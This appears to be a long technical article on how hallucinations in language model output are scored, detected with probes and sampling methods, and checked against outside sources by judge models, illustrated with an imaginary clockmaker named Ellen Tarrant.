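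Across the 17 open models tested, the choice of score mattered more than the model's size or family. All the scores did badly on biographies with few errors, which are the more relevant case for current models. Yeh and colleagues found F1 scores of around 0.2 on them. However, the test put token probabilities at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies and other models supplied the probabilities. Llama may assign a low probability to a foreign town's name even if ChatGPT assigned it a high one.

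### Asking several times and comparing the answers

A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it however often it is asked, while a model that is guessing will tend to give different answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this to score sentences. It has the model answer the same prompt several more times, with some randomness, and checks whether each new response supports the original sentence. In one version, a language model does the checking. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1 and an unclear case as 0.5. With $N$ extra responses and results $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the sentence's score is

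$S = (x_1 + \dots + x_N)/N$

Suppose that of five more articles about Tarrant, one gives 1887, three give other years and one gives no year. The clock sentence then scores $(0 + 3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7$, which is a strong sign of guessing. The method needs only the generated text, but the model has to generate each extra response.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, tested SelfCheckGPT on model-written versions of 238 Wikipedia biographies, with every sentence labelled for correctness. SelfCheckGPT's prompted version had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5 7B. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.623 for token probabilities, because the area depends on the proportion of false sentences, which differs between the datasets.

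Gupta's group also proposed ConFactCheck, which uses less compute because it asks about individual facts instead of generating whole articles again. It picks out names, dates and numbers, turns each into a question, and has a model answer it. A fact scores 1 if the new answer differs from the original and 0 if it matches, unless the model's top five token probabilities were nearly equal, in which case the answer counts as a guess. The sentence's score is the average across its facts. ConFactCheck did worse than prompted SelfCheckGPT on the biographies, scoring 0.86 and 0.85, but about as well on short questions.

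Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. Suppose the model answers the question "When did Tarrant build the clock?" ten times. Six answers give 1887 in three different wordings, three give 1889 and one gives 1891. An entailment model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "1887" and "She finished it in 1887" go together. If $P(c)$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, then

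$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \log P(c)$

Grouping the ten answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The six answers of 1887 use three wordings, with two answers in each. Counting each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy to 1.56 and overstate the model's uncertainty. Some versions weight each answer by its probability, which requires access to token probabilities.

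Neither method can detect an error that the model makes every time. Different models may not share the same errors, so Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, collected answers from several models, and reworded the prompt as well. Their system, FINCH-ZK, has a judge model compare each sentence $b$ with each sample $s_j$ and takes a weighted average:

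$score(b) = \sum_j w_j \, score(b, s_j) \, / \, \sum_j w_j$

As in SelfCheckGPT, a sample that agrees with the sentence counts as 0, one that contradicts it as 1, and a neutral one as 0.5. The weight $w_j$ reflects how reliable the sample is.

On sentences from FELM, FINCH-ZK had an F1 of 49.2%, compared with 46.8% for SelfCheckGPT. Sampling from several models explains little of that gain, since F1 fell by only 0.7 points when all the samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet. Replacing the judge made a much larger difference, with F1 rising to 56.1% when Claude 4 Sonnet judged all the sentences in one request. A strong judge may be catching errors from its own knowledge, which would make the samples less important to the method.

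### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the simplest score to collect. The program asks the model for the probability that its sentence is correct. In a related method, the program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This method needs token probabilities, but it doesn't depend on the model stating a sensible number.

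*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers. On question answering, the true-or-false version beat stated confidence with all four models tested, by 3 to 15 AUROC points. On Llama 3.2 3B, stated confidence averaged 0.58 across all tasks, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.68 or 0.69, depending on how it compared the samples.

Researchers often grade stated confidence with the Brier score, $(s - y)^2$, where $s$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. A false claim stated with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one stated with 60% scores 0.36. If the true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected score is

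$p(1 - s)^2 + (1 - p)s^2$

which is lowest when $s = p$. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or by playing safe, so developers can use the Brier score as a training reward.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to train a model to state its confidence in each claim. Earlier training methods mostly produced one confidence figure for a whole short answer, which does little to help find a hallucinated sentence in a long answer. The 2026 method trains for calibration separately from factual accuracy because the two goals interfered with each other when trained together. Stated confidence performed poorly in *OpenHalDet*, but the models tested were fairly small and were only prompted for a number, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or models trained for the task.

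### Reading the model's activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights:

$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at a chosen layer, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means the token is more likely to be part of a hallucination. The number is trivial to compute, but training the weights takes thousands of labelled examples.

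Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Claude 4 Sonnet to label their probe's training data. They asked open models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so the probe was also trained to flag true details that Claude couldn't confirm.

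To check the labels, one person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Since the test data came from the same process, even a perfect detector of false statements would not get a perfect score.

An entity can contain several tokens of which only one is wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by grading the probe on every token and gradually shifts to grading it on the highest-scoring token in each entity. After training, the probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the network and scores each token as the model writes it. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

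The researchers also tested a stronger probe that uses LoRA, a technique for adding small trainable adjustments to a model's layers. This can change what the model writes, though an extra penalty during training kept the change very small. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | AUROC, long answers | False entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, long answers | AUROC, short trivia answers |
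|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The linear probe catches more than twice as many false entities in long answers as the two token scores. Its advantage is less consistent on short answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

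Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, losing less than 0.05 AUROC. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on them stayed about 0.10 behind on long text, however much training data they had.

The probes transferred well between models. A LoRA probe trained on one model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when applied to another model's text, although that text must be run through the probe's own model. Probes on larger models detected errors better, and smaller models' errors were easier to detect.

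These probes mainly target false names, dates and citations. If all the entities in a false sentence are real, a probe may have nothing to mark. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such sentences, so the probes get some training on them.

### Later work on probes

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and trained it on the same kind of labels. They report that AUROC on long answers by Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.90 to 0.95. However, the reported AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places for every probe, which is hard to believe of two different measures. The share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%.

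In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five probe designs on Llama 2 7B's answers to questions about supplied passages. On 5,000 answers held out from training, AUROC ranged from 0.74 for a design that averages the hidden states over all layers and tokens to 0.86 for a small transformer that processes them in order. This suggests that averaging discards useful information. However, the probes judged whole answers rather than individual sentences, and the labels came from another language model.

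The main evidence against probes comes from *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026). In its tests, linear probes on individual tokens had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. A network that reads the hidden states as a sequence reached about 0.63, while the paper's own method, which doesn't use hidden states, reached 0.77 to 0.83. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, neither picking the best layer nor combining all 32 layers made up the difference.

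Part of the disagreement with Obeso's group may come from what they scored. Their evaluation included only the entities that Claude had marked, so high scores on ordinary words didn't count as errors. In live use, no entities are marked in advance, so a program that takes the highest probe score anywhere in a sentence would probably do somewhat worse than 0.87.

Some probes can flag a possible hallucination before the model writes any text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detectors that read the model's hidden state before it answers from those that read it afterwards. A checking loop could use the first kind to decide whether to search before writing.

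### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 17 datasets, from trivia to computer code, and four main models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each whole answer as correct or hallucinated, so the results apply to sentences only indirectly. These are the AUROCs of eight of the detectors, averaged over the question-answering datasets:

| Detector | Needs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
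|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | Text | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| True-or-false question | Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | Hidden states | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
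| MIND, a probe trained without human labels | Hidden states | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| CCS, a search for a "truth direction" | Hidden states | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The two highest-scoring methods in the table are both probes, but CCS also uses hidden states and doesn't score well. When Li and colleagues averaged all the methods in each access group, the groups' scores on Llama 3.2 3B were nearly equal, at about 0.66. SAPLMA also had an advantage that most users won't have, because it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset.

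Scores also varied by task. On summaries of news articles, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models. On requests to call software tools, SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

Perplexity beat both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy with all four models in this table, without generating any extra answers. Qiao and colleagues found nearly the opposite on some of the same datasets. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, semantic entropy scored 0.80 with Llama 2 7B and perplexity scored 0.32. The two studies used different models and different ways of judging correctness. Trained probes are the best-supported choice where hidden states are available, but the ranking of the other methods is too unstable to rely on without testing them on one's own model and task.

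### Turning scores into flags

Most of these methods score something smaller or larger than a sentence. To get a sentence score from its entities, a program can average their scores or use the score of the most doubtful one. Averaging can hide a single error, as it does with tokens. Under ConFactCheck, a sentence with one wrong fact and three right ones scores only 0.25. Using the most doubtful entity avoids this but penalizes detailed sentences. If a correct entity has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, a sentence with three correct entities has a 27% chance of being falsely flagged, assuming the three are independent. A threshold that suits entities is therefore usually too strict for sentences.

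To choose a threshold, developers need labelled text that they didn't use for training. They typically split their examples into three parts. They train the detector on the first, try many thresholds on the second, and use the third once, to measure how the chosen threshold performs. Without the split, developers can badly overestimate the detector's performance. The simplest probe tested by Salehmohamed and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.95 on its training data and 0.74 on new answers.

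Many studies pick the threshold with the best F1. For the strongest of the April 2026 probes, the best threshold on the validation data was 0.65, but it raised F1 only from 0.640, at the default threshold of 0.5, to 0.645. On the test data the best threshold was 0.47. F1 is also an odd target for a checking loop, where a false alarm triggers an unnecessary search and a miss leaves an error in the answer. It makes more sense to decide how many searches the system can run and catch as many errors as possible within that limit.

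A threshold needs only a good ranking, so the score doesn't have to be calibrated. Calibration matters if the system shows users a percentage, or if its designers want to know how many errors remain below the threshold. A common measure is expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

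$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, |acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)|$

The best-calibrated probe in the April study had an error of 0.10 on the test set, so its confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average. Some raw scores, such as log-probabilities, aren't on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compares several ways to convert them to that scale and uses the one that works best.

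### What commercial interfaces expose

Commercial providers rarely expose their models' hidden states. Qiao and colleagues write that most commercial interfaces return the text and, at most, the log-probabilities of its tokens. Those log-probabilities are enough to compute the mean, the minimum and Lowest Span Confidence, but exact entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If an interface returns only text, developers must rely on the model's stated confidence or compare several answers.

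A customer can still use a probe by running a second, open model as an observer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the observer processes the finished response, and a linear probe scores the average of the observer's hidden states over the response. The probe takes less than half a millisecond, so nearly all the time is spent running the observer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies the same idea to individual tokens to mark the hallucinated words in a response. An observer's hidden states can't directly show whether the model that wrote the text was guessing, but probes transferred successfully between models in Obeso's tests, which suggests that this may not matter much.

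## How is a flagged sentence checked against outside sources?

A flagged sentence may still be correct, so the program has to compare it with evidence. Suppose a model is writing about Ellen Tarrant, the imaginary clockmaker who worked in the imaginary town of Aldersby, and the program flags this sentence: "She built the town clock in 1887 and died three years later."

A full check has six steps. The program splits the sentence into claims, makes each claim understandable on its own, writes a search query, and retrieves passages. A model called the judge then compares each claim with the passages and returns a verdict on it, and the program combines these verdicts into one for the whole sentence.

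### From one sentence to three claims

The flagged sentence contains three checkable claims:

1. Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock.
2. The Aldersby town clock dates from 1887.
3. Ellen Tarrant, the clockmaker, died in 1890.

A language model usually splits the flagged sentence into separate claims. It also has to replace "she" with a name, "the town clock" with a particular clock, and "three years later" with a year.

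Models extract claims from a response fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people compared 410 extracted claims with the responses they came from. One claim misstated the response, and 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds a filter to remove text that no source could confirm, such as hypothetical examples.

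Rewriting can also create an error. If Tarrant finished the clock in 1889 and died in 1892, a draft that wrongly dates the clock to 1887 is still correct that he died "three years later". Rewriting that phrase as "died in 1890" spreads the mistake to a second claim.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes results so far as conflicting on whether splitting a sentence into claims makes verdicts more accurate. It also warns that a wrong verdict on one claim can make the overall verdict wrong. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), developers designed most splitting methods to benchmark language models and did not adapt them to the judge that evaluates the claims.

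### Writing a query and retrieving passages

As with FLARE, searching with the claim itself can favour pages that contain the same error. A question such as "When did Ellen Tarrant build the Aldersby town clock?" leaves out the doubtful year.

Shared names can also cause errors. A search for "Ellen Tarrant died 1890" might return the obituary of a singer with the same name who did die that year, and a judge with no other information would probably label the claim "supported". Adding "clockmaker" to the query and the claim helps, as long as the page about the right Ellen Tarrant mentions her trade.

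Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Embedding search ranks them by similarity of meaning, so it can match "died" with "passed away". Many systems combine the two. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested both on FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets of short claims to check against Wikipedia. They searched 20.8 million passages for 128 claims that human annotators had matched with evidence. Keyword search gave the judge all the necessary evidence for 86 of the claims, and combined search did so for 109.

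The judge usually needs more than the top result. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) searched single scientific abstracts for sentences that settle a claim. The top sentence was relevant for 56% of claims, and the top five included a relevant sentence for 94%.

Finding evidence on the web is much harder. Pavlíček and colleagues also used 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims investigated by professional fact-checkers. Their program searched about 73,000 archived web documents. For 93 of 99 claims, it retrieved nothing from at least one page the annotators had cited, partly because the archive lacked at least one cited page for 60 of them.

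### Missing evidence is not a contradiction

Suppose the program finds a detailed page about the right Ellen Tarrant, but the page has no date of death. The verdict on the third claim should be "not enough evidence". The page would contradict the claim only if it included something incompatible with it, such as a mention of a clock she repaired in 1905. If the judge returned "contradicted", the program would try to correct the date without evidence that it was wrong.

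*LLMpedia* (2026) includes a strict rule in the judge's instructions: "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." Without it, a judge tends to treat missing information as a refutation, which makes the model being judged look less accurate than it is. Models make the same mistake when writing. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models describe restaurants from structured data and found that some read an empty field as "no", so an empty Wi-Fi entry could become a statement that the restaurant has no Wi-Fi.

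A judge can also mistake a passage on the right topic for support. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained the same small model on different kinds of "not enough evidence" examples. When the examples contained only a placeholder instead of evidence, the model learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly but failed on all 54 test cases with relevant but incomplete evidence, labelling most of them "supported". When they instead trained it on passages that share many words with the claim but don't settle it, the model recognised 69% of those cases.

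Pavlíček and colleagues saw a similar problem with a prompted language model. Their Wikipedia test included 65 claims with the reference label "not enough evidence". When the program searched a tiny collection of passages that had nothing about the subject of most of these claims, it labeled 49 correctly. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found pages about the subjects but labeled only 14 correctly. Nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "contradicted". A few of these verdicts may have been right, since a wider search can find evidence that the annotators missed.

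### Entailment models and prompted language models

An entailment model takes one passage at a time and estimates the probabilities that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. A prompted language model takes the claim and several passages together and outputs a verdict. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same five sentences for each of 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts.

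| Judge | Macro-F1 | "Not enough evidence" claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 0.32 | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 96% |

The rule for combining the five sentences accounts for much of the entailment model's poor score. If $R_i$ is the relevance of sentence $i$, and $p_i^{ent}$ and $p_i^{con}$ are its probabilities of implying and contradicting the claim, the support score is

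$P_{ent} = \frac{\sum_i R_i \, p_i^{ent}}{\sum_i R_i \, p_i^{ent} + \sum_i R_i \, p_i^{con}}$

The program returned "supported" if this score was at least 0.52. The formula leaves out the neutral probability, so five irrelevant sentences can still produce a firm verdict. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards support, so the score was 0.551 and the program returned "supported". On the scientific claims, all of which had evidence for or against them, the entailment model was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for the language models.

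The researchers also tried accepting a firm verdict only when both judges agreed, and returning "not enough evidence" otherwise. With Qwen3, this fixed 11 errors but overturned 133 correct verdicts. Still, when the two judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

Language models can combine facts from several passages, but they also misjudge evidence they have been given. When Pavlíček and colleagues used small collections in which the evidence was easy to find, their system still gave the wrong verdict on 62 of the 228 claims that had evidence. In 56 of those cases, the model judging the claim had received all the evidence it needed.

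One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough evidence", which was also wrong.

For claims about what someone had said, another rule checked whether the evidence identified the speaker. It mistook "35% of revenue goes to states" for such a claim because it parsed "states" as a verb. Seven of the ten verdicts the rule blocked had been correct.

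Judges can also be too literal. In the same study, when a film was described as science fiction, the judge didn't count that as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. It also sometimes didn't divide two numbers to check a percentage. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often marked a claim as false just because it contained a rounded number, until the researchers changed the prompt.

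### Larger judges and repeated votes

A larger model isn't always better at judging claims against evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models 300 AVeriTeC claims, along with the annotators' evidence and some unrelated passages. Qwen 3.5 9B gave the right verdict on 186 claims, while the 27B version did so on only 156. The larger model returned "not enough evidence" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When it gave a firm verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

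The more cautious model may be the better choice if the program only adds a warning to undecided claims, but if the program deletes them, using that model will remove more true statements.

The smaller model's score rose to 196 when the researchers asked it five times, reordering the passages each time, and took the majority verdict. In a separate test, they removed the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. Depending on the setup, the models still gave firm verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims, perhaps from memory.

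### Letting the judge search for itself

A search agent chooses its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again. This should help when the first search misses something. For example, the first search might find a page that mentions Tarrant's workshop, and a second could find the workshop's owner. Pavlíček and colleagues compared such an agent with a single search over the full collections, using Qwen 3.5 9B for both.

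| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62% | 57% | 36% | About 1 |
| One search, run again | 66% | 52% | 38% | About 1 |
| Search agent | 66% | 52% | 42% | 8 to 11 |

Rerunning the single-search system changed its scores about as much as switching to the agent did. A further test on 714 Wikipedia claims showed no clear gain from the agent either. All the AVeriTeC scores are also low, given that a program that always answered "contradicted" would get 66% on that dataset.

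This is weak evidence against search agents in general, because the model was small and the researchers had used the 293 main claims while developing the system. They cite an earlier study in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER. The best models of late 2026 may well make better use of extra searches.

### How often judges disagree with people

Studies that use a language model as a judge often ask people to check a sample of its verdicts. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the judge and human annotators agreed 93.1% of the time on whether a cited source supported a claim, but the sample had only 30 examples. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people reviewed a judge's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses. Two accepted more than 99% of the verdicts, and the third accepted 92%.

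The latter paper warns against treating these figures as proof of near-perfect reliability. The reviewers saw each verdict before deciding whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to accept it. They also rejected so few verdicts that the study could hardly measure whether they caught the same errors.

Judges are much less accurate on harder claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence, accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC. The judges returned "not enough evidence" for 8% to 38% of the claims that annotators had marked as supported or contradicted.

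Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. Two annotators marked the hallucinations in each RAGTruth response. Niu and colleagues report that the annotators agreed 92% of the time on whole responses, but only 79% of the time on the exact words. A judge's error rate therefore partly depends on how clear-cut the claims are.

### Combining the claim verdicts

For the Tarrant sentence, suppose the judge finds a page that names her as the builder and dates the clock to 1889. The page supports the first claim and contradicts the second. No page gives her date of death, so the verdict on the third claim is "not enough evidence".

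A strict rule marks a sentence as contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, as "not enough evidence" if none is contradicted but at least one is undecided, and as supported only if every claim is supported. Under this rule, the flagged sentence is contradicted. The program should also keep each claim's verdict, since only the year needs correcting and the date of death needs different treatment.

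Under this rule, the judge's errors add up across the claims in a sentence, just as false alarms add up across its entities.

Some systems use a proportion instead. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, describes a system that checks each section of a long document with an entailment model and calculates

$coverage = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$

It accepts a section if coverage is at least 0.8, so a section with ten claims can pass with two of them unsupported or contradicted. The threshold is stricter for short sentences. If a sentence has three claims, all three have to be supported, because two out of three is 0.67.

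### How SURE-RAG tests whether the evidence is sufficient

Some claims can only be checked against several passages together. Suppose the model writes that a woman from Leeds built the Aldersby clock. One page names Tarrant as the builder and another gives her birthplace as Leeds, so neither page alone supports the whole claim. If a program scores each page separately and keeps the highest support score, it may accept the claim after finding only the first page. If it averages the scores, several irrelevant pages can outweigh one clear contradiction.

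*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, May 2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. A small model first estimates whether each passage supports the answer, refutes it or is neutral. The program then summarises these estimates by measuring how many claims have support, how strong the best support and the best refutation are, how much the passages disagree, and how uncertain the estimates and the search results are. A simple classifier uses these measurements to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient".

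The system gives the answer to the user only if the verdict is "supported" and the score

$s = P(supported) - \beta u$

reaches a threshold. Here $u$ combines several signs of uncertainty, including missing and conflicting evidence, and $\beta$ sets how heavily they count.

To test SURE-RAG, the researchers built 4,026 examples from 900 HotpotQA questions. In some, they kept the question and answer but removed a necessary fact or replaced the evidence with passages that didn't settle the question. In others, they changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. SURE-RAG reached a Macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for averaging the passage scores. On a matched sample of 438 examples, GPT-4o reached 0.73. Whenever the researchers removed necessary evidence, SURE-RAG's estimated probability of support fell.

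Much of the benefit seems to come from considering the passages together, whatever the method. A model of the same type that read all the passages at once scored 0.89. Search scores that the researchers created along with the benchmark also helped SURE-RAG, which scored 0.84 without them.

The system is most useful when it answers only the questions for which its confidence is highest. When it answered 30% of the questions, 16% of those answers lacked sufficient support, compared with 26% for averaging. When it answered 70%, it had no advantage over averaging.

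SURE-RAG was much worse than GPT-4o at detecting unsafe answers (F1 of 0.33 versus 0.74) on HaluBench, a separate hallucination benchmark with longer, more natural answers. The main experiments used short answers with one claim each, so they don't show how well SURE-RAG would check a detailed sentence.

### From FActScore and SAFE to EAVer

Tools for fact-checking long answers were first built to grade models. Kang's group used one of them, FActScore (2023), to test EVER. SAFE (2024) checks an answer's claims with web searches. It can make up to 13 calls to language models and search engines for a single claim, five of them searches. FActScore and SAFE both check each claim separately, so an answer with ten claims about Tarrant can lead to ten sets of searches that return many of the same pages.

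Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, a system from September, trained one model to handle the whole process. It works like this:

1. The model lists the claims in a response. It gives each one a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a label for its main subject, such as "ellen_tarrant".
2. It groups claims with the same label.
3. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs one search for the whole group.
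4. After a search, it writes a one-line memo of the important evidence. The memo stays in its input, so the model can use it for later claims.
5. It labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported".

The system would probably run one search for all three Tarrant claims. That saves effort, but a query about the clock may not return anything about her death.

To train EAVer, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the correct labels and had it produce 1,447 worked examples with real searches. Smaller models then learned from these examples without seeing the labels separately. The best version of EAVer uses Qwen3 8B.

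The researchers compared EAVer with older systems on two datasets. One is called VeriFastScore, which is also the name of a rival system that runs a search for each sentence and then extracts and judges the claims together. The other, FaStFact-Bench, has human labels and was not used to train EAVer. The FIRE system keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. The last column shows the share of unsupported claims that each system wrongly accepted.

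| System | Searches per response | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 42% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 36% |

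EAVer has the highest Macro-F1 on both datasets and uses about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. It still accepts more than a third of unsupported claims, and on the human-labelled data it beats Claude Opus 4.8 without search by only two points. An extra round of training on wrong verdicts reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted, for example from 38.5% to 34.2% on the VeriFastScore data for a version based on Qwen2.5 7B.

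The confidence step saves the most searches. On FaStFact-Bench, EAVer ran 4.1 searches per response. Removing the confidence step raised this to 7.7 and lowered Macro-F1 by about two points. Searches per response rose to 6.4 without the grouping and to 5.7 without the memos.

Confidence didn't predict accuracy well, however. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make precise search queries. A search on a familiar subject can return pages with several plausible answers. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a page may contain both years.

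EAVer would need two changes to work inside a generation loop. It can group claims from distant sentences because it checks finished responses. A loop that pauses after every sentence could only carry the memos forward. EAVer also labels claims "unsupported" whether they were contradicted or just couldn't be confirmed, but a program that repairs text needs separate labels for the two.

### Checking against the world or against supplied documents

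Sometimes the relevant evidence is a fixed set of documents, such as a contract, a patient's records or a company's annual reports. Singh designed RH-RAG for organisations that can't send confidential reports to an outside provider. Its judge compares each claim only with passages from those reports.

This kind of check can show whether a statement is faithful to the documents, but not whether it is true. If a staff handbook still gives last year's holiday allowance, a summary that repeats the figure can pass the check and mislead the reader.

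Annotators for RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses from six models, marked details as hallucinations if the supplied text didn't contain them, even if they might be true. One example is a statement that a restaurant accepts credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. Such additions were more common in these responses than direct conflicts with the source.

A judge can find conflicts with a document without knowing the subject. In another example from Niu and colleagues, a passage recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gives weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures. A model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 as the best time, an error the judge can find by comparing the answer with the passage.

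Outside sources can provide evidence that a claim is true and expose an error that the supplied documents share. But an unsuccessful search proves much less, because a judge can't read every page and archive that might mention Ellen Tarrant the way it can read a whole contract to establish that a clause isn't there.

### When the source itself is wrong

A verdict of "supported" is only as reliable as the source. A local history site may have the wrong year for the Aldersby clock, and an old page may name a mayor who has since left office. The source may also repeat a model's mistake. If someone publishes a model-written biography that wrongly gives the year as 1887, a later search can return that page as support for the same error.

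Several pages that give the same date may all have copied it from one place, so counting them as separate evidence would make the claim look much safer than it is. SURE-RAG measures whether passages agree, but none of its features measures whether a source is reliable or independent, so five copies of one error would look like strong support. EAVer's instructions to the model also don't cover how to weigh a good source against a poor one. FActScore avoids the problem by treating its reference source as reliable, but it misses whatever that source leaves out.

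Judges can also fail to use good evidence about a source. In four of the AVeriTeC cases, the passages showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators labelled these claims refuted, but the judge returned "not enough evidence" because the passages didn't address the event itself. Its reasoning was defensible, since a made-up story could happen to be true, but it gave almost no weight to the claim's origin, which was a strong reason to doubt it.

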